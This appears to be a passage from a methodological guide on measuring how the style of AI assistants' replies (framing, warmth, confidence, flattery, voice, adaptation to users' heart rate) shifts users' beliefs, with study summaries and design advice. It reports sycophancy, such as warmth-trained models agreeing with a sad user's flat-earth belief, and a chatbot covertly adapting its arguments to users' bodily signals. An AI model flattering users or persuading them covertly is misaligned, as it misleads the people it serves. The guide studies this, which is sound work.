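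Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect but found it smaller. A 2014 project in which 36 teams repeated the experiment found an effect 53 to 67 percent as large as the original, according to *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025). Gaines gave 1,000 Americans a similar choice about COVID-19 restrictions in autumn 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 points, which could easily be chance. The gains version mentioned saving "200 of those 600 people", and Gaines notes that repeating the total made it more obvious that the two options had the same expected result. But most of the eleven other pandemic estimates Gaines collected were at least as large as the 2014 figure.

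Some critics doubt that the two wordings are equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the sure option better in the gains version. When he added the word "exactly", the gap shrank from 32 points to 16, though the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per group instead of 38 and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly".

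The classic wordings also leave out part of each outcome, the 400 deaths in the first and the 200 survivors in the second. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly from Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested 81 pairings of positive, negative and complete descriptions on more than 1,400 people. Whether a description was positive or negative explained much of the variation in people's choices, but a considerable framing effect remained. According to FORRT, an open-science group that tracks replications, DeKay found the same in 2026 with 1,697 people, 477 of whom chose between completely described options.

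A tester can keep the facts the same across framings by stating what happens to both groups each time, as in "200 will be saved and 400 will not be saved" and "400 will die and 200 will not die".

### AI summaries and edited news

When an AI summarises something, it has to choose what to emphasise. In a 2026 study, Daniel Karell and colleagues compared GPT-4o's summaries of two events in twentieth-century American history, a large strike and a series of student protests, with summaries from Wikipedia. The AI's summaries were factually accurate, but people who read its default versions reported more liberal opinions than people who read Wikipedia's, and those who read versions with a conservative slant reported more conservative opinions, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*. The shifts were slight, roughly from leaning moderate to leaning somewhat liberal.

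In PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, Karell says the summaries probably shifted opinions because few readers knew much about the events. He would have expected no effect for something like the September 11 attacks. The study is good evidence that accurate summaries can move opinions. But two separately written summaries differ in the facts they include as well as in their wording, so the shift can't be attributed to wording alone.

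*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) came closer to changing only the wording. OpenAI's o3-mini replaced words in left-leaning opinion articles from MSNBC to make them more appealing to conservatives. Conservative readers rated the edited articles about as biased and as trustworthy as the originals, and were no more open to the articles' point of view. o3-mini also simulated readers with the same backgrounds and attitudes, and these simulated readers did respond to the edits on every measure. A tester who uses a model in place of human participants could therefore find a framing effect that people don't show.

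Framing can also change how readers feel about a text without changing their position. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), AI-written stories that stressed people's experiences earned more respect and trust than stories dominated by opinions, but the type of story did not shift readers' stances on the issue. Here too, the stories differed in content as well as framing.

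### What happens when developers train a model to be warm

A warm reply makes the speaker seem well-meaning. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a model can become warmer without changing its answers. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies more warmly while keeping the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

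| Type of question | Increase in wrong answers after warmth training (points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 percent, and warmth training raised these by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects the mistake, while the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees.

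Retraining alone doesn't seem to explain the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on a blunt, emotionally neutral version of the same conversations, and these did about as well as the originals or better. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, could also increase errors, though by less and not as consistently.

Surprisingly, the models became less accurate even though the warmer replies they were trained on kept the facts of the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth often goes together with not contradicting people in the human writing that models learn from, so training a model to be warmer may also make it less likely to contradict users. The study did not measure readers' beliefs, so it isn't evidence that warmth persuades. Its main lesson for testers is that asking a model for a warm answer may change the content as well as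 the tone. It is safer to write the answer first and then warm up the wording, but the result still needs checking against the original, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with 50 of their rewritten replies.

### Flattery and agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models approved of the writer's behaviour in 51 percent of these cases.

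They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people talked with an approving or disapproving AI for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with approval than with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

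| | Imagined dispute, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source also varied (801 people) | Real dispute, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

These are large effects for a single exchange, but approval ("You did the right thing") is a claim, not a peripheral cue. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. There was no neutral group, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The effects may have arisen because approval reassured people, because disapproval made them doubt themselves, or both.

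In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied tone independently of approval, making half of the replies warm and informal and the other half neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends, and it did not significantly change the effect of approval. If the experiment measured the effect of tone about as precisely as that of approval, it would probably have missed an effect smaller than about 0.45 points. Warmth may therefore matter a little, but probably much less than approval.

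In the second experiment, people trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but the supposed author made no significant difference to how right they felt. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports two experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect their donations. A tester who measures only trust could therefore wrongly conclude that a friendly manner persuades people.

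Testers also need a different measure of influence for sycophancy, because it pushes people in different directions. If an assistant agrees both with car owners who prefer repair and with those who prefer replacement, the shifts in their opinions can cancel out in the average. To detect these shifts, testers have to record each person's opinion beforehand and measure afterwards whether it became stronger.

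### Spoken conversations

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied whether sycophancy helps an AI persuade people in speech. They asked 616 people in the UK to place themselves on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told the AI to maintain one of these two positions or gave it no position, and they never told it to persuade. A control group recorded their own views instead.

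Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI was assigned that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned that one. With no assigned position, the AI still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". This may reflect a lean from training, although Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for "too far" may be scarcer.

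Another model classified GPT-4o as sycophantic in 98 percent of the transcripts where GPT-4o had no assigned position and in 87 percent of those where it had one. Sycophancy had no clear link to opinion change (an estimated −0.05 points, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.4). But after sycophantic conversations, people felt the AI agreed with them more, enjoyed talking to it more and found it more persuasive. The link with perceived agreement was stronger when the AI had an assigned position, which suggests flattery can hide a disagreement from the user.

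This null result is weaker evidence than you would expect from 452 conversations, because only about 40 of them were free of sycophancy and the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random.

The AI also argued differently depending on its position. When it defended "too far", it hedged in 89 percent of conversations, compared with 56 to 66 percent in the other two groups, and changed the subject about twice as often. It engaged with the reasons of 24.5 percent of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7 percent when it defended "not far enough". It also offered evidence less often, in 88 percent of conversations compared with 98 percent. Content and style changed together, so it isn't clear which made "not far enough" more persuasive. Participants found the AI about equally persuasive whichever side it took, so their impressions were a poor guide to its influence.

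The experiment also cannot show what voice itself adds, because it had no text condition and did not vary how the AI spoke independently of what it said.

### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

Headsets and watches can give an assistant information that users don't know they are sharing. Wei and colleagues tested this with 24 people who wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they had expressed. In two of the four, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the measurements. Participants learned only after the second conversation that the model had access to them.

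In the first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards that position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in persuasiveness ratings fell to 0.33 points, while the signals' effect on opinions showed no clear change. If that pattern held up, telling people about the technique would make them like it less without protecting them from it. But the disclosure always came halfway through, so the fall could also be an effect of order. Even after the disclosure, one participant "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with the signals.

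The experiment also doesn't show that the chatbot interpreted anyone's bodily signals correctly. The model received both the measurements and instructions to adapt in the conversations with signals, and neither in the others. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in 99.6 percent of cases when the model had both, 15 percent when it had only the instructions and 3 percent when it had only the data. The model needed some numbers, but random ones might have worked just as well. Giving it another person's measurements would test this.

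The signals also changed how the chatbot argued. On average, 68 percent of its replies contained a question mark when it had the signals, compared with 92 percent when it didn't. It may have been more persuasive with the signals because it made more statements and asked fewer questions, or because it made different arguments. The study had only 24 participants and the topics differed between conversations, so the result should be tested in a larger study.

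### Which cues a tester can vary alone

| Cue | Can the claims stay the same? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence frame | Yes, if every version states both halves of each outcome | Readers may infer the speaker's opinion from the frame |
| Emphasis frame | Only if the versions differ in order or prominence | Adding or dropping a consideration changes the content |
| Warm tone | Yes, by rewording a finished reply | A model that tries to be warm may change its answer |
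| Compliments | Sometimes | "You've looked after this car well" is also evidence about the car |
| Agreement with the user | No | The verdict is itself a claim |
| Voice | Yes, if different voices read the same script | In live conversation, the assistant's words vary |
| Adaptation to bodily signals | Not in live conversation | The assistant uses the signals to change its replies |

Cues that can't vary alone are still worth testing, as long as the tester doesn't attribute their whole effect to style. The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues is a good model. For the car, a tester could write one reply that agrees with the owner's plan and one that disagrees, each in a warm and a neutral version. Comparing the warm and neutral versions of the same reply gives the cue effect of warmth, and comparing agreement with disagreement gives the combined effect of changing the verdict and the reasons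 for it.

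## Building replies that differ only in style

To measure a cue effect, a tester needs matched replies, which are two or more versions of a reply that make the same claims and differ only in style. The conspiracy experiment removed most of the arguments, but matched replies keep them, so a difference in belief between groups must come from the style if nothing else in the text has changed. Most of the work in building matched replies is making sure that nothing else has changed.

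### Writing the two versions

Suppose a resident asks an assistant whether the council should replace the parking on Mill Road with a bus lane. A tester wants to know whether a confident answer persuades people more than a hedged one. The tester begins with a list of bare claims, all invented here:

1. The lane will cut the rush-hour bus trip from 14 minutes to 10.
2. About 6,000 people a day ride those buses.
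3. The plan removes 60 parking spaces.
4. The two nearby car parks have room for those cars.
5. Some shops will lose customers who drive.
6. The council should go ahead.

The confident version is:

> The council should clearly go ahead. I'm certain the lane will cut the rush-hour bus trip from 14 minutes to 10. About 6,000 people a day ride those buses. The plan removes 60 parking spaces, but the two nearby car parks definitely have room for those cars. Some shops will undoubtedly lose customers who drive.

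The hedged version is:

> The council should probably go ahead. I'd guess the lane will cut the rush-hour bus trip from 14 minutes to 10. About 6,000 people a day ride those buses. The plan removes 60 parking spaces, but the two nearby car parks probably have room for those cars. Some shops will perhaps lose customers who drive.

The two versions differ in four expressions. Both refer to the assistant as "I" once, and they are equally long, which matters because people may trust longer answers more. A third, neutral version omits all four expressions.

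The hedges have to change how sure the assistant sounds without changing what it predicts. For example, "I'd guess" can be added to "the lane will cut the trip to 10 minutes", but changing "10 minutes" to "somewhere between 10 and 13 minutes" would make it a different prediction.

There are three common ways to produce many pairs of replies that differ only in style. Templates with a slot for the claim keep the content fixed, but Du and colleagues acknowledge that their templates may not reflect the variety of natural language. Human editors write more naturally but cost more. A language model is fast and cheap, but it makes changes that nobody asked for.

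### Checking the claims

Suppose a model's first attempt at the hedged version says that the lane "could cut the trip by up to four minutes", leaves out the car parks and adds that results in other cities have varied. It still reads like a cautious version of the same answer. A comparison with the list shows the differences:

| Claim | Confident version | Model's hedged draft |
|---|---|---|
| Bus trip falls from 14 minutes to 10 | Present | Changed to "up to four minutes" |
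| 6,000 people a day ride the buses | Present | Present |
| 60 parking spaces go | Present | Present |
| Nearby car parks have room | Present | Missing |
| Some shops lose customers | Present | Present |
| The council should go ahead | Present | Present |
| Results in other cities have varied | Absent | Added |

If this draft persuaded fewer people, the tester couldn't tell whether the hedging or the weaker case was responsible. Someone who has not seen the original list should extract the claims from each version, because a person who knows which claims a text is meant to contain tends to find them there. A model can do a first pass of the extraction.

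Telling a model to preserve a text's meaning doesn't ensure that it preserves the text's certainty. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to paraphrase single-sentence scientific findings. Between 37.5 and 64 percent of the paraphrases were more or less certain than the original. Across all the sentence-level tasks in the study, most of the models increased the certainty of claims more often than they decreased it. The researchers then added instructions to keep the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the certainty the same. With all three instructions, the average share of paraphrases that changed the certainty fell only from 50.6 to 40.1 percent, although increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common.

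These were mostly small, cheap models. Larger versions were not consistently better, but a tester should still measure the rate for the model they plan to use. Unwanted shifts in certainty are most dangerous when the test is about some other cue. If a model makes a reply both warmer and more certain, the tester may attribute to warmth an effect that certainty caused.

### Checking the style with raters

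Raters who take no part in the main experiment should confirm that the confident version sounds more confident. Belem and colleagues found that methods which score each text separately miss small differences in certainty, so they compared texts in pairs. They gave a language model the original and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B" and had it choose which was more certain, on a five-point scale from clearly A to clearly B. They ran each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. On 240 pairs, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual rater. People disagreed a good deal about which text was more certain, so a tester who uses human raters needs several for each pair.

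The raters should also judge qualities that are meant to stay the same, such as friendliness and clarity. If the hedged version also seems friendlier, the tester has varied two cues.

In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) carried out most of this procedure with people. One group wrote 343 short arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration, about half of them in a humble style. A second group edited each argument to reverse its humility and keep everything else the same. A third group of 1,400 people judged the texts. Because the edits went in both directions, any clumsiness they caused appeared in both styles. The researchers discarded the 5.95 percent of texts in which the edit had moved rated humility the wrong way.

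Humble wording made arguments seem less aggressive by 0.57 points on a five-point scale and less persuasive by 0.16 points, with an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.30. This is decent evidence that humility makes arguments less persuasive, but style probably isn't the only cause, because the researchers' definition of humility includes considering counterarguments, which are content. In their example, the editor changed a demand to pass gun control "immediately" into a wish to see it passed "soon", and changed guns "are" weapons of murder to guns "can be". A claim list would have caught both changes. Readers also rated how persuasive the text was, which doesn't show whether it changed their minds.

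Readers also found the humble texts less informative, by 0.17 points, although the editors were told to preserve the content. Either the edits removed information or the tone made the same content seem less informative. In the second case, raters who grade finished replies to check that their arguments are equally strong may score the confident one higher because of its tone. A tester who then adjusts for "argument strength" will remove part of the effect they want to measure. Raters should instead grade a plain list of the claims, without seeing either reply.

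### Hidden differences between texts

Random assignment makes the people in each group alike, but not the texts they read. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, call a feature such as tone a latent treatment because researchers can change it only by changing the words. Changing the words may also change other features of the text.

Invented figures for campaign advertisements illustrate the problem. In this example, attacking an opponent lowers turnout by 8 percentage points on average, and discussing policy raises it. Attack advertisements also discuss policy less often than other advertisements, so comparing turnout between people who saw the two kinds gives a drop of 10.7 points, even with perfect random assignment. The extra 2.7 points come from the difference in how often the advertisements discuss policy.

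Some researchers let the texts differ and try to correct for the differences afterwards, using a language model's numerical summary of each text. But a good summary also records the cue, so confident texts have no hedged counterparts with similar summaries to be compared with. When Tierney and colleagues tried two methods of this kind on data with a known answer, both failed, while one of the methods based on simple word counts was nearly always accurate. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, first remove the information about the cue from the summary, which gave better estimates in simulations. They needed a correction because they produced their texts by adjusting a model's internal activity, and they say such adjustments are rarely "surgical" and likely to disturb related features.

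*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) also proposes using a language model to make such inferences more reliable. Tierney and colleagues object that an earlier version of this approach depends on an untestable assumption about the model's inner workings. A tester who can write the replies has a simpler option, which is to make them match in everything but style and let a sceptic read both versions.

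### Why one pair of replies is not enough

Even a perfectly matched pair shows only the effect of confident wording in that one answer about Mill Road. Perhaps "I'm certain" sounds absurd in a forecast of bus times but would be fine in an answer about medicine. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles, published in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019, that used text as a treatment. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, 97 percent used a single text for each condition.

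Fong and Grimmer tested whether mentioning an American commitment to Hong Kong raised support for its protesters. They wrote 100 versions of the statement and combined them with other arguments, giving 555,660 possible texts. Mentioning the commitment raised support by 5.2 points out of 100 in the first run, with about 2,000 people, and by 2.7 in a second run of similar size. Many versions included dates, which could have raised support by making the commitment seem long-standing. Because other versions had no dates, the researchers could adjust for this without a new experiment, and the estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5.

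In the bus-lane test, the equivalent is to write matched replies to 20 or more questions, about cycle paths, parking fees, school buses and so on, with different confident and hedged phrases in each. The analysis compares the two versions of each reply and then averages:

cue effect = average over replies of (belief after confident version − belief after hedged version)

The statistics must also account for these 20 replies being a sample of all those the tester could have written. Judd, Westfall and Kenny make this case in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Psychologists routinely treat their participants, but not their materials, as a random sample, which can seriously bias the results. The remedy is a mixed model, a form of regression that estimates how much results vary between people and between messages, and widens the uncertainty accordingly. For the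 same reason, *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends repeating a study with new messages as well as new participants, and often with more messages than in the original.

The statistical model has to allow the cue's effect to vary between messages. Wu and colleagues tested confident wording on 240 claims, and their model allowed some claims to produce larger belief shifts than others but assumed that confident wording made the same difference for every claim. This probably matters little with 240 claims, but with five it could make a chance result look reliable.

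Uri Simonsohn and two colleagues disagree with the emphasis on large samples of messages, and in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* they propose a systematic procedure for choosing messages and a plot of the result for each one. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that five to ten well-chosen messages can be more than enough, because the main danger is that a message works for the wrong reason. One study he reanalysed used 20 pairs of scenarios to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal a secret misdeed if it was intentional. On average they did, but nearly half the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Readers may have found it more acceptable to reveal the deliberate cut because they wanted to get him help.

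The two views are easy to combine. A tester needs many messages to support a claim about confident wording in general, but should still check each one, because an average over 20 replies can hide three badly matched pairs.

### Crossing the cue with arguments and attention

A cue effect shows that style changed belief, but not how. To find out, the tester can vary three things independently, as Petty and Cacioppo did in the exam experiment:

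- **Wording:** confident or hedged.
- **Arguments:** strong, such as the time saved and the number of passengers, or weak, such as a councillor's fondness for buses.
- **Attention:** high, if the plan affects the participant's own town next year and there is plenty of time to read, or low, if it concerns a distant town and the participant has to remember an eight-digit number while reading.

This gives eight groups and four cue effects. The invented figures below show how many points of support for the bus lane confident wording would add under each of three explanations.

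| What confident wording does | Low attention, strong arguments | Low attention, weak arguments | High attention, strong arguments | High attention, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts as a peripheral cue | +5 | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| Makes people think harder | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the arguments seem sounder | +1 | +1 | +4 | +4 |

The first two rows apply the test described earlier, in which a cue makes both strong and weak arguments more persuasive, while extra thinking widens the gap between them. Both effects should be largest when people pay little attention. If confident wording makes arguments seem sounder, its effect should instead be larger among people who read the arguments closely.

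Before interpreting the results, the tester should check that strong arguments persuade readers more than weak ones do, and that this difference is larger when readers pay close attention. If it isn't, the attempt to vary attention has probably failed.

### How many people a test needs

If the expected effect d is in SD, the planning formula given earlier, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, becomes

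n per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A result has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5 percent test, and the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80 percent of studies to pass.

The test can use fewer people if the tester also measures belief before the reply. Someone who liked bus lanes beforehand will probably like them afterwards, so subtracting what the first answer predicts removes much of the variation between people. If the two answers have a correlation of r, the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, the test needs 36% as many people.

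| Effect | Points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25 | People per group | With a prior measure (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD | 9 | 121 | 44 |
| 0.10 SD | 2.5 | 1,568 | 565 |
| 0.034 SD | 0.85 | 13,564 | about 4,900 |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for opinions that people already hold. In the control group of the feminism experiment by Frantzi and colleagues, answers before and after had a correlation of 0.94, which would cut the last figure to about 1,600. But nobody in that group talked to an AI, and persuasion lowers the correlation because it moves some people more than others. The correlation may also be lower for opinions about a bus lane that participants have never heard of.

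The prior question also has drawbacks. It reveals what the study is about, and it seems to weaken the effect of repetition, as described earlier. One compromise is to ask it several days earlier, among a dozen questions on other subjects.

All the figures in the table assume that the cue effect is the same for every message. If it varies between messages with an SD of *v*, and each person reads one of *m* messages, then

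(standard error)² = *v*² ÷ *m* + 2 ÷ n

Adding participants shrinks only the second term. If the average effect is 0.10 SD and *v* is also 0.10, a tester using 20 messages needs about 2,580 participants per group instead of 1,568. With seven or fewer messages, no number of participants is enough.

The crossed design needs even more people. Testing whether a cue effect is larger under low attention means comparing two differences, each with its own error. Detecting a 0.10 SD gap between the two cue effects takes about 3,136 people in each of four groups, or 12,544 in all, which is four times the total needed to detect a simple effect of the same size. A tester who copies the design of the exam experiment should therefore use larger groups than it did.

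### Choosing what to measure

The obvious outcome to measure is belief, for example how likely readers think it is, from 0 to 100, that the lane would shorten bus trips. Support for the lane is an attitude and needs a separate question, since a reader may accept every fact about the buses and still prefer to keep the parking.

Testers should ask separately how certain people are of their answers. Confident wording might leave the average belief at 60 but make people surer of their answers, and therefore less likely to look anything up. A tester who measured only belief would miss this effect.

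It also helps to ask participants which option the assistant recommended. Participants in the study by Wu and colleagues misread the AI's recommendation in 9.8 percent of trials. Those errors were spread fairly evenly across the confidence levels, but heavy hedging could obscure the recommendation in a different experiment. The hedged reply would then persuade less simply because fewer people understood it.

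Ratings have no consequences for the people who give them, so the best tests include a choice that does. The tester could give each participant a dollar to divide between a charity that promotes public transport and one that does something unrelated, or offer to send the participant's comment to a real council. Yes-or-no choices need large samples. Detecting a rise from 50 to 52 percent takes about 9,800 people per group. If the policy is real, the claims in the replies must also be true, because the experiment could influence a real decision.

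Finally, the tester should ask participants about their belief again a week or a month later, without showing them the reply again. A change that rests on a cue may have faded by then. If 30 percent of participants drop out, a study that needs 1,568 people per group at the end has to start with 2,240 per group. The tester should also check that the groups lost similar numbers.

### Keeping the purpose hidden

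People who guess that a study is about tone may resist the confident reply, or go along with it to be helpful. The exam experiment used a cover story about broadcast quality. A tester could tell participants the study is about how people use assistants to learn about local issues, which is true but doesn't mention style.

The safest design shows each person one version of one reply. Wu and colleagues instead had each person judge 24 replies at three levels of confidence, in random order. Their design needs far fewer participants because it compares each person with themselves. But someone who reads "I'm not sure" in one reply and "undoubtedly" in the next can see what is changing. If participants have to read several replies, the tester can give each person the same style throughout and add unrelated tasks in between.

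Participants should answer questions about their belief, certainty and choice before questions about the assistant's manner or what they noticed, because asking "How confident did the assistant sound?" draws attention to its confidence. Afterwards, researchers should tell participants what the study was testing and give them accurate information about any invented claims.

### Matching style in a live conversation

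In a conversation, nobody can prepare the replies in advance, because they depend on what the user asks. The tester can put a rewriting step between the model and the user instead:

1. One model reads the user's message and writes a plain reply.
2. A second model rewrites that reply in the style assigned to the user.
3. A third model lists the claims in both texts and compares them.
4. If they match, the user receives the rewritten reply. If not, the second model tries again, and after three failures the user receives the plain reply with a stock phrase such as "I'm certain that" or "I'd guess that" attached to its main claim.

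The neutral group's replies should go through the same steps, so that every group waits equally long and gets text that a model has rewritten. The first model should see only the plain versions of its earlier replies. If it sees the confident versions, it may continue in that style and start making bolder claims to match.

The tools for the third step are immature. The simulator in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) splits each persuasive message into separate claims at every turn, and a tester could do the same with replies. Belem and colleagues extended their certainty comparison to whole documents by first pairing up the claims, but they have not fully validated that version against human judgements. People should therefore check a sample of the conversations. If the check misses a changed claim in 5 percent of replies, about a third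 of eight-reply conversations will contain at least one missed change.

Rewriting replies cannot control how users respond to them. A user who reads "I'd guess the lane will cut the trip" may ask why the assistant is unsure and get a reply about the forecast's weaknesses, while one who reads "I'm certain" may say thanks and leave. From the second reply on, the two groups receive different claims, even if every rewrite is perfect. In the heart-rate experiment by Wei and colleagues, conversations were 0.77 turns shorter on average when the chatbot had the bodily signals, though its replies were about equally long with or without them.

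Comparing beliefs at the end of such a conversation still fairly tests the style's overall effect, including the effect of the questions it prompts or discourages. It doesn't isolate the cue effect, because the content is no longer the same. A comparison right after the first reply does, since users wrote their opening messages before seeing any style. A tester can therefore ask a random half of the participants for their belief at that point and the rest only at the end. A tester can also record some conversations, rewrite the assistant's side in both styles and show them to new participants. This keeps every claim fixed, but the new participants are reading someone else's conversation and cannot ask about the shops.

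## Measuring whether users noticed the influence

Comparing matched replies can show that confident wording made people more supportive of the bus lane, but not whether they noticed the influence. Asking them "Did the assistant influence you?" is an unreliable way to find out. They may think the question is about whether the wording was confident, whether their view changed, whether the reply favoured one side, or whether the assistant meant to persuade them. They also can't know what they would have believed after a different reply.

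Even when an assistant's wording has an effect on average, nearly all users could say it didn't influence them without any of them being mistaken. In the car example, the assured wording raised support for repair by 4 percentage points. If it did so by changing only 4 decisions in 100, the other 96 people are right to say it made no difference.

### Shoppers and estate agents

The classic evidence that people misjudge what influenced them comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their own studies, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it mattered.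 Nisbett and Wilson argued that people can't observe the causes of their own judgements, so they explain them using general ideas about what usually matters, such as the quality of the knit. Outsiders who only hear about a situation often give the same explanations as the people in it.

Experts can be just as unreliable. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment, published by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale in 1987, on how listing prices affect valuations of a house. The listing price influenced the valuations of estate agents, who had an average of seven to nine years' experience, as strongly as those of students. The students admitted using the price, but the agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

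The agents may have believed this. Or they may have known that the price affected them but been unwilling to say so, since clients pay an agent for an independent opinion. A denial alone isn't enough to tell which.

### What makes a good measure of awareness

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that many well-known claims of unconscious influence rest on poor measures of awareness. They object that shoppers in the stockings study were asked the wrong question. If shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, they would tend to choose the rightmost pair. They would then be choosing by quality, as the shoppers themselves said, and position would matter only because it set the order of the comparisons.

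The same applies to an assistant's tone. Suppose an assistant's "I'm certain" convinces a resident that the bus lane will save four minutes, and she supports the lane for that reason. If she says she supports it because it saves time, she is right about the immediate cause of her opinion but leaves out the assistant's stated certainty, which led her to believe the claim.

Better questions can also reveal knowledge that earlier studies missed. In the Iowa gambling task, players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. A 1997 study reported that players began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why. When Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more detailed questions in 2004, players who chose well usually knew which decks were better.

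Newell and Shanks propose four criteria for a good measure:

| Criterion | What it requires | How a study of an assistant could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Nothing affects people's reports that doesn't also affect their behaviour | Participants hide suspicions because they fear losing their pay |
| Relevance | The questions cover the information that actually guided the behaviour | The survey asks about "manipulation" when the wording only made one claim seem likelier |
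| Immediacy | People report during the behaviour or straight after it | The survey comes at the end of an hour-long session |
| Sensitivity | People have the same cues and as much help in remembering as they had when they acted | Participants can't look back at the conversation |

Sher and Winkielman (2014) don't accept Newell and Shanks's overall conclusion. They agree that the evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but think Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is. They also argue that the way the mind is organised makes it likely that people use information they can't report. In their reply, *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell reject the starting assumption that all decisions are unconscious.

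Another commentary, Uhlmann's *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, concerns the use of null results. A claim that people were unaware depends on failing to find awareness, and small studies can easily miss it. If none of 50 participants reports steering, the true rate could still be about 6 percent.

An auditor doesn't need to settle most of this debate. An influence that a user never recognises is covert, whether she didn't notice the information or noticed it but didn't realise it was influencing her. But the four criteria still matter, because a poor question can make an influence that everyone noticed look covert.

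### From open questions to full disclosure

Any question about influence gives participants a hint, so a tester should begin with the ones that reveal least.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Open explanation | "Why do you support or oppose the bus lane?" |
| Ownership | "How much of this conclusion is yours, and how much is the assistant's?" |
| Funnel questions | "Did anything about the replies stand out?", then "Did the assistant seem to prefer one option?" |
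| Forced choice | "Which did the assistant favour, the bus lane or the parking?" |
| Disclosure | "We told the assistant to sound surer about the bus lane. Would you like to change your answer?" |

Asking participants to explain their opinion in their own words reveals almost nothing about the study, so a participant who mentions the assistant's tone has probably noticed it. Not mentioning the tone is much weaker evidence that a participant missed it, because the question asks for reasons, and the assistant's tone isn't a good reason to support, for example, a bus lane. To test whether participants know more than outsiders about what influenced them, the tester can describe the situation to outsiders and ask them to guess what participants would say. If participants are no better than outsiders at naming what influenced them, they are probably guessing too.

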